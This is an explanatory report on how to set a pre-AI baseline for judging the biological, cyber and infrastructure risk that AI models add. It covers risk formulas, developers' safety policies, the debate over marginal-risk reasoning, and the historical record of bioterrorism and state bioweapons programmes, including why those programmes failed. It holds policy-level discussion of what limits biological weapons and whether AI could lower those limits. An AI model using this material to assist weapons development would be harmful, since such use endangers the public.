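# Biological, cyber and infrastructure risk before generally available AI: the baseline for judging what AI adds

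## What a pre-AI baseline is

A pre-AI baseline is an estimate of how much danger the world faced before general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, became widely available in late 2022. Researchers, governments and AI companies use these estimates to judge how much danger a new model adds. The discussion mostly concerns deliberate or accidental releases of pathogens, attacks on computer systems, and failures of power grids, utilities and government networks. All of these happened before such models were widely available. Viruses escaped from laboratories, criminals shut down hospital computers with ransomware (malicious software that locks or steals data to force its owner to pay), and power grids failed because of storms, neglect and occasionally sabotage.

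The baseline became a practical matter in September 2023, when the companies that build the most capable models began to publish safety policies. These policies commit them to testing their models for dangerous abilities and adding protections when a model crosses a threshold. Twelve companies had such a policy by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Many of the thresholds depend on whether a model gives a would-be attacker substantially more help than that person could already get, which leaves open what counts as already available.

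### Absolute and marginal risk

Absolute risk is the total amount of risk, whatever its cause. Marginal risk is the difference between that total and some baseline. These are the definitions that Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in London, use for AI models. A simple formula puts numbers on both:

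risk = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses these four factors to model nine kinds of computer attack and expresses the results as expected economic damage per year.

In an invented example, 200 criminal groups each try a certain attack five times a year, one attempt in fifty succeeds, and each success costs the victim $500,000. That makes 1,000 attempts, 20 successes and $10 million of damage a year. If an AI model doubles the chance of success and changes nothing else, the absolute risk rises to $20 million a year, of which $10 million is the model's marginal risk.

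In general, if AI multiplies the four factors by *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, the marginal risk is (*abcd* − 1) times the baseline. A 27% rise in each factor therefore multiplies the total by about 2.6. If there are only twenty groups, not two hundred, the estimates of the baseline, the new total and the marginal risk are all ten times too high, even if it is true that the model doubles the risk. Judging how serious the added risk is therefore requires knowing the baseline as well as the multiplier.

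To state AI's effect, we need the pre-AI value of each factor as well as the total, because the factors determine how much worse AI could make things. Twenty successes a year could come from 1,000 attempts of which 2% succeed, or from 40 attempts of which half succeed. A model that made every attempt succeed would multiply the damage by fifty in the first case but only by two in the second. If nobody could succeed without AI, the baseline is zero, so AI's effect can't be expressed as a multiple of it, and AI accounts for the whole risk.

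Murray and colleagues first estimate the no-AI values from intelligence on cyber threats, historical cases and expert review. They then asked nine security experts how far AI would shift each factor in one of their nine scenarios. The experts' answers varied much more for the number of actors, the number of attempts and the damage than for the chances of success. This is partly because a probability cannot exceed one, while the number of attackers has no such limit. Still, it suggests that the number of people who will try is the hardest part to estimate, and laboratory tests of an AI model can't measure it.

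The formula's weakness is that it multiplies averages. Skilled attackers may try less often than amateurs, succeed more often and do far more harm, and a single average for "the actor" hides these differences. Separate scenarios for each kind of attacker help, but they help less where a few extreme events account for most of the losses, because the average harm then depends on events that may not have happened yet.

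Absolute risk is hard to estimate, and one alternative is to measure the difference AI makes directly. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) proposes this for organisations that want to replace an existing process with an AI system but have no reliable record of correct outcomes to grade either one against. Williams and colleagues likewise consider marginal risk easier to measure in general, because catastrophes are rare and the evidence about them is thin. A controlled trial, for example, can compare a group using an AI model to a control group that has only the internet. The difference gives some indication of uplift, the improvement in a person's ability to do harm that comes from using the model. But such a trial measures a change in only one factor. Converting that change into an amount of danger also requires the other three factors, which have to be estimated from evidence outside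 the trial.

### Where to draw the line in time

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and the end of that year is the natural cut-off for incident records. Before ChatGPT, the general public had no capable chatbot. Developers, however, use different baselines. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) measures help with biological and chemical weapons against the tools available in 2021. For its threshold on novel biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) uses a world with access only to the best AI models as of 2023. That world is not strictly pre-AI, because it includes GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. If the models of 2023 gave little real help with such weapons, the two baselines are nearly the same.

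For computer attacks, there is a case for a later date. In August 2024, researchers at Stanford published Cybench, a set of 40 tasks from hacking competitions. The best model they tried solved fewer than one in five without guidance. Murray and colleagues say AI-enabled cyber offence became a concrete risk in 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated the Astra model as the first to reach the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, meaning that the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

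AI need not change all four factors at the same time, so a baseline that runs to the end of 2024 does not suit all of them. ChatGPT could write a fluent fraudulent email when it was released, so attempts per actor may have started to rise in 2023, while the chance of breaking into a hardened system probably changed much later. Data from 2023 and 2024 are therefore reasonable evidence about difficult intrusions without much AI help, but poor evidence about the pre-AI volume of phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money).

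Biology has the opposite complication, because specialised AI tools came before generally available AI. DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's shape from its sequence, won an international prediction contest in 2020, and its code and a large database of predictions became public in July 2021. Other groups were already using machine learning to design new proteins. A "pre-AI" baseline for biology therefore includes some AI, but not a general-purpose model that a person without training can question in plain language. OpenAI's baseline of 2021 tools clearly includes AlphaFold. Google DeepMind's "baseline without generative AI", as quoted by METR, is less clear, since some protein-design tools are themselves generative.

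"The world as it was in 2022" and "today's world without AI models" are different baselines. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, points out in its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (June 2025) that threats change over time for reasons unrelated to AI. Synthetic DNA may get cheaper, a government may start or stop sheltering a criminal gang, or hospitals may replace their old software. Anyone who attributes the whole difference between 2022 and 2026 to AI counts such changes as effects of AI. A trial with an internet-only control group avoids this problem because it tests both groups in the same year. Comparisons with historical records need some adjustment for whatever else changed.

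### Pre-AI and post-AI baselines

So far the baseline has been a world with little or no modern AI. A developer can also compare its new model with a world that already contains other developers' models. In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Alaga and Chen (2025) call the first a pre-AI baseline, which might, for example, assume only 2023-level technology, and the second a post-AI baseline, which includes the most risk-enabling models already available. Alaga and Chen reviewed developers' safety policies and found the companies inconsistent about which baseline they meant.

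The choice of baseline changes the answer a great deal over time. Suppose ten models come out one after another, and each raises the existing risk by 10%. If the risk before the first model is 1, it is 1.1 after the first, 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21 after the second, and 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, after the tenth. Against a post-AI baseline, every developer reports the same small increase of 10%. Against the pre-AI baseline, the increase is 61% after the fifth model, more than 100% after the eighth, and 159% after the tenth.

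A rule that forbids any model from adding more than, say, 25% to the existing risk would allow all ten models. Tightening the rule helps less than one might expect, because developers can make smaller increases. Twenty models that each add 5% would raise the risk to 2.65 times its original level, almost the same total as the ten. The rule doesn't limit the total increase because it limits only the size of each increase, not the number of them.

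The Frontier Model Forum calls this gradual rise "risk creep". It also sees drawbacks in a fixed standard. If a company set its standard in 2023 and never adjusted it, the standard would be clear and consistent, but it could put a careful developer at a disadvantage if rivals went ahead with weaker safeguards. The Forum doubts that companies could keep to a fixed standard without industry-wide or international standards.

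The ten-model sum is an illustration. Nobody has shown that real models add a constant percentage, and some may add nothing or help defenders enough to reduce the risk. But the accounting problem arises whenever most models add risk and the reference point rises with each addition, whether or not the figure is 10%.

### What the developers' policies use

Williams and colleagues found in October 2025 that at least six developers referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to their competitors' models. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, and OpenAI has added a second document. The table lists the clauses and the date of each version.

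| Developer and version | Baseline for judging a model dangerous | Allowance for other developers' models |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | Only the best AI models of 2023 (novel chemical and biological weapons) | Anthropic may argue that its own systems add relatively little to the risk from others, subject to extra reporting and approval |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* version 2, April 2025 | Tools available in 2021 (known biological and chemical threats, novice users) | OpenAI may adjust safeguards if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable ones |
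| Google DeepMind, version 3.0, September 2025 | No generative AI (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats) | Google DeepMind may adjust security levels if similar models are public under weaker security |
| Meta, February 2025 | A threat scenario that would not occur without this particular model | Part of the threshold itself |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Tools and information now available, including models that anyone can download | Part of the assessment itself |
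| Amazon, February 2025 | Other public research and existing tools, such as internet search | Unclear whether "tools" includes other AI models |

The first three companies use both baselines. They judge whether a model is dangerous by comparing it with a world that had little or no generative AI, but allow themselves to consider competitors when deciding how much protection it needs. This division seems sensible for measurement, because a dangerous ability remains visible even if someone else's model has it too. If there is any risk creep, it occurs when the companies decide on safeguards.

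Meta's test, by contrast, seems to count a scenario only if it would be impossible without the particular model being assessed. Once one model makes a scenario possible, later models with the same ability would not meet the test. The Frontier Model Forum's account supports this reading, since it describes Meta as looking for outcomes that existing tools, including other frontier models, could not already produce. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

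The "Marginal risk" section of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* attaches conditions to this allowance. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that a rival has released such a system, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. The newer *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how OpenAI meets its legal obligations in California and the European Union. When it came out, OpenAI (2026) described the *Preparedness Framework* as still the foundation of its approach. The *Preparedness Framework* may change, however, since Constantin (2026) reported in August 2026, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that a rewrite was under way.

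Anthropic made a deeper change when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks below acceptable levels, though it reserved the right to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent ones. The rewrite dropped the promise to reach an acceptable absolute level of risk regardless of what other companies do. In version 3.4, Anthropic instead commits to reporting the absolute risk that remains after its protections, and to acknowledging when that risk is significant even if its own share looks small. If it finds the industry-wide risk high and relies on a marginal argument to go ahead, it must also publish how its models and protections compare with competitors', what benefits it expects, and what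 it has done to press for regulation. When that argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and a separate body of trustees must approve the report, not just the chief executive.

### The dispute over marginal reasoning

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and co-authors, makes the best-known case for judging AI models by the risk they add. Several studies had shown models with downloadable weights producing alarming text. Kapoor and his co-authors asked what a model added if, for instance, it gave facts about a dangerous pathogen that were already on the internet. Similarly, a convincing phishing email written by a model still has to get past the spam filter. They proposed that anyone who claims a risk should first state the threat, then the risk and defences that exist without the model, and only then the evidence that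 the model makes things worse. Most of the research they reviewed had not made that comparison.

Judging AI by the risk it adds to a pre-AI baseline is hard to dispute as a rule of evidence. Without that baseline, every old danger that a chatbot can describe would count as a danger of chatbots, and regulators could restrict models, which has drawbacks, without reducing the actual threat. European transport regulation has a similar principle, that a new system must be at least as good overall as the existing state of the art.

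Disagreement begins when a developer uses marginal risk to decide what it may do. Each company can point to the others and may be right that its own contribution is small, but no company takes responsibility for the total. Williams and colleagues compare this to a worker who spends a career in five asbestos mines, where exposure in any two would have been enough to cause the disease. Each mine owner can truthfully argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but courts in some jurisdictions would still hold all of them liable. Williams and colleagues also find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more people.

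Marginal reasoning misleads most when the danger is already large, which is unfortunately when a company would most want to use it. Suppose five developers each have an independent 20% chance of releasing a model that leads to a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. With only four developers it would be 59%, so the fifth can say that it adds 8 percentage points. But each of the five can say the same, and their answers add up to only 41 points, which leaves 26 points of the risk uncounted. If each developer's chance is 1%, the total is 4.9% and the separate answers add up to 4.8 points, so marginal reasoning is close to harmless.

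Even if its logic is accepted, the argument depends on facts that companies may not have. A developer would have to know how capable a rival's model is and how good its protections are. In May 2025, Anthropic was not certain whether its own Claude Opus 4 had crossed a threshold, and released it under the stricter protections as a precaution. The argument also holds only if lowering one company's safeguards gives attackers nothing new. Williams and colleagues doubt this because some attackers won't know that the riskier model exists, some will find it hard to switch to, and two models with different strengths may be more useful together than either alone. The harm from accidents, such as harmful medical advice, probably grows with the number of users in any case.

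Defenders of the marginal approach have two main replies. One is that acting alone may not help. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, adds in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the company's policy had always allowed for revising key commitments if others did not adopt similar ones. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI preferred honesty about such constraints to commitments that a company would not keep, but worried that other developers would treat the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

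The other reply is that a developer's marginal contribution to risk can be negative. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a company that builds AI carefully, publishes its safety methods and draws competitors into copying them can leave the world with less risk than if it had never existed. Amodei runs Anthropic, so he is defending his own firm, and he concedes that leading also speeds up the whole field. The claim could well be true, but its baseline is a world without Anthropic, which nobody can observe, and a company that was making things worse could offer the same defence.

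The objection is much weaker against a fixed pre-AI baseline. The tenth developer in the earlier example would have to report that risk was now 159% above the starting level, not just 10% higher than before its release, regardless of who caused the first nine increases. The worry about less careful rivals bears on how the developer should respond to that figure, which is a separate question. Alaga and Chen recommend that developers state which baseline they use, disclose more about the factors behind the risk, and prepare to bring the combined risk down by the time it becomes unacceptable.

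## Recorded biological attacks and failed weapons programmes

The largest public list of terrorist attacks is the *Global Terrorism Database*, which START, a research consortium at the University of Maryland, compiles from news reports. It holds more than 200,000 cases since 1970. *Bioterrorism* (Tin, Sabeti and Ciottone, 2022) identifies 33 attacks with biological weapons in the database between 1970 and 2019. They killed 9 people and injured 806. These attacks make up about 0.02% of all those in the database, or roughly two every three years worldwide. The United States had 21, Kenya three, Britain and Pakistan two each, and five other countries one each.

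Two cases account for most of the casualties. In 1984 the Rajneeshees, a religious cult in Oregon, contaminated restaurant salad bars with salmonella to keep local people from voting in a county election. *Historical Trends Related to Bioterrorism* (Tucker, 1999) counts 751 cases of food poisoning, none fatal. In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States and sickened 17 others. If the database uses the same figures, these two cases account for 768 of the 806 injuries (95%) and five of the nine deaths. The attacks on the list injured an average of 24 people each, but the average falls below two if the Oregon case is excluded.

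The count of 33 attacks also overstates how many people or groups decided to attack, because the database apparently lists the 2001 anthrax letters as many separate attacks. Tin and colleagues write that anthrax was the most common agent and that a single suspected perpetrator in the United States was behind the vast majority of the reported attacks, so the number of attackers must be well below 33.

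### Other counts

Researchers who use other sources or definitions get quite different numbers. *Going Viral*, an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at the US Military Academy, reports 38 biological events for the same database and years. It also reports 107 for POICN, a database of incidents involving non-state actors and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Weapons* counts 123 biological events since 1990. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* takes its figures from a 2015 risk analysis and notes that other estimates of biological crime and terrorism range from 0.35 to 3.5 events a year.

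| Source of the count | Period | What it includes | Events | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tin and colleagues | 1970–2019 | Terrorist attacks | 33 | 0.7 |
| Combating Terrorism Center | 1970–2019 | Terrorist attacks, same database | 38 | 0.8 |
| *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* | 1972–2014 | Terrorist incidents | 42 | 1.0 |
| Tucker | 1960–1999 | Terrorist events, including plots and hoaxes | 55 | 1.4 |
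| Tucker | 1960–1999 | Criminal events, such as murder and extortion | 66 | 1.7 |
| *A Descriptive Analysis* | 1990–2020 | Events involving violent non-state actors | 123 | 4.0 |

The highest rate is about six times the lowest, and much of that gap probably comes from differences in what researchers count as an event. Hoaxes alone can inflate the count. Tucker reports that the FBI used to open about a dozen investigations a year into chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials. It opened 74 in 1997 and 181 in 1998, but about 80% of the incidents were hoaxes, so the fifteenfold rise in investigations is a poor measure of danger. The wave of anthrax threats in 1998 followed heavy news coverage of the arrest in Las Vegas of a man whose anthrax was harmless.

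A count limited to terrorism also leaves out many of the deaths. Tucker found eight criminal attacks with biological agents that caused casualties. They killed 29 people, about three times as many as died in all the terrorist attacks that Tin and colleagues found. Each crime had few victims, and such crimes may have become rarer or less deadly. The 2015 analysis lists 24 of them between 1990 and 2015, with one death in total.

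Carus (2015) found in *The History of Biological Weapons Use* that some uses of biological weapons reported in the literature never took place or rest on poor evidence. Tucker's project commissioned detailed studies of seven groups and individuals reported to have acquired or used biological agents, and two of the reports appear to be untrue. However, Carus also concluded that illicit use has been more common than many people realise, though its effects have been limited.

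### Who tries

One set of statistical models covering 1990 to 2016 compares groups and individuals who sought biological weapons, including some who never carried out an attack, with violent extremists who did not seek them. The type of actor and its ideology seem to be the most important predictors of pursuit. Pursuit was less likely in ethnically divided countries and, less consistently, in better-governed ones. Such models can include only known pursuers, so a trait that makes people easier to catch will look like a trait that makes them want biological weapons.

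The perpetrators in Tucker's five confirmed cases shared a paranoid or apocalyptic worldview, a sense of their own grandeur, and the lack of a wider group of supporters who might have restrained them. The Combating Terrorism Center similarly rates apocalyptic cults as the groups most interested in sophisticated biological weapons. About 17% of the incidents in POICN had idiosyncratic motives, such as a personal grudge or a delusion, which are hard to predict from a list of dangerous organisations.

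Most terrorists have good reason to avoid contagious agents, because an outbreak would also reach their own supporters. For this reason, the Combating Terrorism Center expected COVID-19 to discourage more groups from using such agents than it attracted. This lowers the number of actors and attempts in the previous section's formula, but it offers little reassurance if the few who remain want to kill indiscriminately.

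### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, ran the most extensive biological weapons programme uncovered outside a government. According to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, the cult began as a yoga studio in the mid-1980s and had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995. It controlled some two dozen properties there, had offices in three other countries, and spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological programme had studied agricultural and veterinary medicine and then virology at doctoral level, and another senior member was a physician. The cult's leader, Shoko Asahara, had long predicted an apocalypse, and decided to hasten it after the cult won hardly any votes in Japan's 1990 parliamentary election.

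Aum Shinrikyo tried to spread biological agents in 1990 and again in 1993, and Tucker counts ten attempts in all. There were no known human victims, and cult members who accidentally exposed themselves did not fall ill. The cult's leader, Shoko Asahara, came to believe that American officials had exaggerated the danger of bioterrorism to trick groups like his into wasting effort. The cult developed chemical weapons at the same time, and its release of the nerve gas sarin on the Tokyo subway in March 1995 killed at least 12 people.

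Much of what is publicly known about the programme comes from interviews with the cult's former leaders, some of them on death row. Yuki, Hough and colleagues (2011) conducted the interviews for *Aum Shinrikyo* in a team led by Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary. Bleek, who worked on the project's early stages, calls the programme's failure overdetermined. The programme had several problems, and fixing any one of them would probably have left the others in place.

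Analysts disagree somewhat about what to conclude from Aum Shinrikyo's failure. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, concluded that killing many people with a biological weapon may be far harder than officials and journalists had often suggested. But Rosenau also thought cults particularly badly suited to the work, because scientific judgement suffers in a paranoid, fantasy-prone and sometimes violent organisation. Bleek likewise blames bungling as much as the difficulty of the task, and warns that a later group might be more competent. One case is not enough to establish whether the main obstacle was the biology, which would have stopped most other groups too, or the cult's own failings, which other groups might not share.

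Luck also played a part. The Danzig report, published by the Washington think tank CNAS (2011), describes the police pursuit of the cult as lax, yet occasional police action led the cult to shelve its weapons programmes several times. In 1990, for example, the police arrested three of its leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. The cult thought a raid was imminent and dismantled its facilities, which the police did not know about. Danzig compared the threat from such cults to Russian roulette, in which most chambers are empty but one may be loaded.

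### The anthrax letters of 2001

The 2001 anthrax attack was a far smaller operation but did much more harm. Shortly after the attacks of 11 September, someone sent at least four and possibly five letters containing anthrax through the US mail. The National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) records 22 cases between early October and late November, half inhalational and half skin infections. All five people who died had the inhalational form.

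In 2010 the Justice Department closed the investigation and announced that Bruce Ivins had planned and carried out the attacks alone. Investigators had interviewed more than 10,000 witnesses on six continents. Ivins, an anthrax researcher at the US Army's infectious disease institute in Maryland, had died by suicide in July 2008 while prosecutors were preparing the case, so no court tested the evidence.

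An important part of that evidence was genetic. The FBI concluded that the anthrax in the letters descended from the contents of a particular flask at Ivins's institute. At the FBI's request, a National Academies committee reviewed the science. Its report, *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011), found that the genetic similarities were consistent with the FBI's account. But investigators had not definitively explored other explanations, such as the same mutations arising independently, and the data did not rule out other sources. The committee's chair, Alice Gast, told reporters that the evidence was consistent with the FBI's conclusions "but not as definitive as stated" (Associated Press, 2011).

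GAO's *Anthrax* (2014), an audit by the US Congress's watchdog, found further weaknesses. The FBI's contractors had each developed their genetic tests differently, one had skipped a key verification step, and the FBI had not attached measures of uncertainty to its results. The FBI also did not fully understand how the mutations it used as markers arise.

The National Academies committee did not consider whether Ivins was guilty or see classified material, and GAO took no position on the FBI's conclusions. The Justice Department replied that science alone rarely solves a case and that it had based its conclusion on the whole investigation, including a large amount of ordinary police evidence that the committee had not examined. That reply is fair, but the case never reached trial, so outsiders are left to judge it for themselves.

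The attribution matters considerably for the baseline. If the FBI was right, a specialist with years of practice and legitimate access to the pathogen carried out the deadliest biological attack in the database. The attack is then evidence of what an expert insider could do without AI, but almost no evidence of what an untrained person could do. If the FBI was wrong, the culprit might have been another insider or someone with much less training. In the latter case, the danger from outsiders before AI was greater than the official account implies.

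### The Soviet programme

Governments have shown that biological weapons are possible at a scale no terrorist group has approached. The public literature supports claims that 23 states had, probably had or possibly had a biological weapons programme in the past century, and that most of these programmes were small and unsophisticated. Use has been rarer. The Center for the Study of Weapons of Mass Destruction (2021), part of the US National Defense University, lists covert German use in the First World War, substantial Japanese attacks on China in the Second World War, and very limited known use since 1945.

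The Soviet Union had by far the largest programme. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, dates its start to about 1928 and describes a second generation, based on genetic engineering, that began in about 1972, the year the Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons. President Boris Yeltsin ordered an end to the offensive programme in 1992 and admitted that it had broken the treaty, but Russian officials have since denied that the programme was ever offensive.

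Estimates of the programme's size vary. The Federation of American Scientists' guide *Biological Weapons* gives 25,000 to 32,000 employees in 20 to 30 laboratories and institutes, while other estimates reach at least 50,000 people. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes five military facilities and a complex of nearly 50 civilian institutes and production plants. Even the lowest staffing estimate is more than twice Aum Shinrikyo's membership in Japan.

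Soviet scientists turned several well-known pathogens into weapons, and an accidental release of anthrax from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 killed dozens of people. Contrary to some of the most alarming stories about the programme, the Soviet Union never completed or tested a system for delivering biological weapons by intercontinental missile, according to FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a summary of the standard history by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas.

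In the summary, Leitenberg and Zilinskas also judge Western intelligence on the Soviet programme in the 1970s to be meagre and often of dubious value. They learned more from interviews with former scientists and others than from declassified records, and the military archives remain closed. After some 900 pages of research, they still could not establish why the Soviet government wanted the weapons or whom it would have used them against. Intelligence agencies knew little about an organisation with tens of thousands of employees, so a lack of reports about small groups is weak evidence that none exist.

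### The tacit-knowledge explanation

In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a scholar of weapons proliferation, offers one explanation for this poor record. She argues that the difficulty comes after obtaining the pathogens and equipment, because living organisms change and respond to how people handle them, and workers need long practice to cope with the problems that arise. Analysts tend to reason from nuclear weapons, where obtaining the material is the hardest step. Biological weapons look easy by comparison because pathogens occur in nature and most laboratory equipment has ordinary uses.

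Much of that skill is tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and cannot get from written instructions. Scientists pick it up from colleagues over months or years, and it fades without practice. In a large project, some of it is held by the team as a whole, so no single member could write it all down. A published paper therefore contains only a fraction of what its authors know. Secrecy makes this knowledge harder to acquire and share, because a hidden programme cannot easily recruit, consult outsiders or let its own members talk freely to one another.

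Ben Ouagrham-Gormley supports this with interviews with former weapons scientists and a comparison of what programmes spent with what they achieved. The Soviet Union spent an estimated $35 billion over about sixty years, but its work on engineered pathogens did not get beyond an exploratory stage. The United States spent about $700 million over 27 years and produced a small arsenal. Iraq worked for twenty years and produced ineffective bombs. Aum Shinrikyo spent about $10 million over six years without success. Kathleen Vogel, who studies how governments assess biological threats, similarly argues that American analysts pay too much attention to materials and equipment and too little to the people and working conditions in laboratories.

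The comparison is suggestive, but it doesn't isolate the effect of tacit knowledge. Stalin purged many Soviet microbiologists, including the programme's founder, and Aum's leaders were paranoid and easily distracted. These programmes might have done badly even if a manual had contained everything their scientists needed to know. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also judges state programmes by what a military would want for its money, but a state can fall far short of that and still have a very dangerous weapon.

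Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a paper from the RAND research institute, argue that the tacit knowledge barrier is overstated. Their main historical example is Anders Behring Breivik, the Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. They also examine earlier efforts to document laboratory work on viruses. They use these cases to identify what makes a technical project succeed, and argue that a language model can put these elements into words. They then talked to three AI models from 2024 about a biological task and judged the models' guidance to be accurate. In their view, safety assessments create a false sense of security when they count on an attacker's lack of tacit knowledge.

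Their argument is a serious objection to any claim that laboratory skill is mysterious. Knowledge is often called tacit only because nobody has written it down or because a beginner does not know what to ask. A patient adviser could help with both problems. The historical failures can't show whether that help would be enough, because Aum's members had no such adviser in 1993.

The example of Breivik is less persuasive because he made explosives, which are chemistry, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument is about living things. Aum offers a closer comparison, because the same organisation, with the same leader and money, killed people with a chemical weapon but failed with biological ones. Breivik also advocated biological weapons in his manifesto, as Bleek points out, but no evidence has emerged that he obtained any. We also can't tell from one success how many others tried something similar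 and gave up.

The disagreement is about how much of an expert's practical skill an adviser can pass on in words, and how much a person must learn in the laboratory. An assessment of a model's answers can show that the instructions are correct, but not that a beginner could carry them out. If words can convey most of the skill, the failures before 2022 are a poor guide to a world with capable AI models; otherwise, the need for hands-on skill remains largely the same barrier as before.

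### What fifty quiet years can show

No terrorist carried out a mass-casualty attack with a biological weapon between 1970 and 2019, if the term means an attack that kills, say, 100 people or more. Many definitions would also include the Oregon attack, which had 751 patients. Fifty years is a short time in which to observe a rare event, so this record does not show that the annual risk was close to zero.

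Suppose that such attacks happen independently of one another, at a constant average rate of *r* per year. The chance of seeing none in *n* years is then e^(−*rn*). To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with fifty quiet years, set that chance equal to 5%:

e^(−50*r*) = 0.05, so *r* = ln(20) / 50 ≈ 3 / 50 = 6% per year

This is the 95% upper bound, and statisticians call the shortcut of dividing three by the number of observations the "rule of three". If the true rate were above 6%, the chance of fifty quiet years would have been less than one in twenty. But quite different rates below 6% fit the record well:

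| True rate per year | Average gap between attacks | Chance of none in 50 years | Chance of at least one in the next 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 17 years | 5% | 45% |
| 2% | 50 years | 37% | 18% |
| 1% | 100 years | 61% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 95% | 1% |

The 6% bound is the highest rate that the record alone doesn't exclude, and the calculation gives no reason to think the actual rate is close to it. The record also barely helps in choosing between lower rates. Fifty quiet years are only about 1.6 times as likely at a rate of 0.1% as at a rate of 1%, although the danger is ten times greater at 1%. Lowering the bound to 1% would take 300 quiet years.

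A Bayesian calculation gives a single estimate but requires an assumption about which rates were plausible beforehand. If all rates start out equally plausible, the average estimate after fifty quiet years is 2% and the upper bound is again 6%. Another standard starting point, the Jeffreys prior, gives more weight to low rates, and with the same evidence it halves the average to 1% and lowers the upper bound to 3.8%.

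These differences are large when measured in deaths. The attacks that Tin and colleagues counted killed nine people in fifty years, or about 0.18 a year. If a mass-casualty attack would kill 100,000 people on average, a figure chosen purely for illustration, a rate of 0.1% per year would mean 100 expected deaths a year, more than 500 times the recorded average. Nearly all the expected harm would come from a kind of event that has not happened yet, so the recorded death toll is a very poor estimate of the baseline.

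There is even less evidence on how often a serious attempt would succeed. Many of the attacks in the databases were never meant to kill large numbers of people. Bleek knows of only two efforts outside governments to make and spread an airborne biological weapon, Aum's and the 2001 letters. Neither caused mass deaths, and the sender of the letters may not have wanted to. If we still count both as independent attempts, the 95% upper bound on the chance of success, *p*, is about 78%, from (1 − *p*)² = 0.05. Counting Aum's ten releases separately wouldn't narrow this much, because the same people were repeating the same failure.

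### Missing attempts and a changing world

All these calculations depend on a complete list of events, but the list has gaps. The private security firm that collected the data before START lost its records for 1993, the year of Aum's anthrax releases, during an office move, and researchers have never fully recovered them. The database contains only one biological event in Japan for the half-century, compared with the ten attempts that Tucker counts. Neighbours complained of a foul smell during one of the 1993 releases, and the police collected samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack two years later.

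Public-health investigators did not at first recognise even the Oregon outbreak, the attack with the most victims, as deliberate. That became known only when the cult collapsed and former members talked. Tucker's database, like START's, contains only events that reached the police or the press, so a person who tried to grow a pathogen at home, failed and gave up would almost certainly appear in neither.

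A successful mass-casualty attack would be much harder to miss than a failed one, unless people mistook it for a natural epidemic. So the count of zero successes is fairly reliable, and the main uncertainty is the number of failures. Hidden failures would mean that attempts succeed less often than the known cases suggest. Twenty additional serious, independent failures would lower the upper bound on the chance of success from 78% to about 13%. But hidden failures would also mean that more people are trying, and a tool that raises the chance of success does more damage where many people try and fail than where few try at all, as the invented example in the previous section showed.

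The assumption of a constant rate is also doubtful. Attackers copy one another, as the hoaxes of 1998 showed, so one successful attack could make others more likely. Technology also changes, and because scientists had built viruses from synthetic DNA by the early 2000s, the 1970s may be poor evidence about 2022. If only the twenty years before 2022 resemble the world just before general-purpose AI, the upper bound rises to 3/20, or 15% a year. Counting from 1945 would lower it to about 4%, but that assumes terrorists in 1950 had much the same opportunities as terrorists in 2020.

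Comparing decades within the database is inconclusive because researchers changed how they collected the data. Staff recorded attacks as they happened until 1997, other researchers reconstructed the next ten years mostly from archives, and START greatly expanded its news sources in 2012. START warns that these changes may explain part of the difference between periods.

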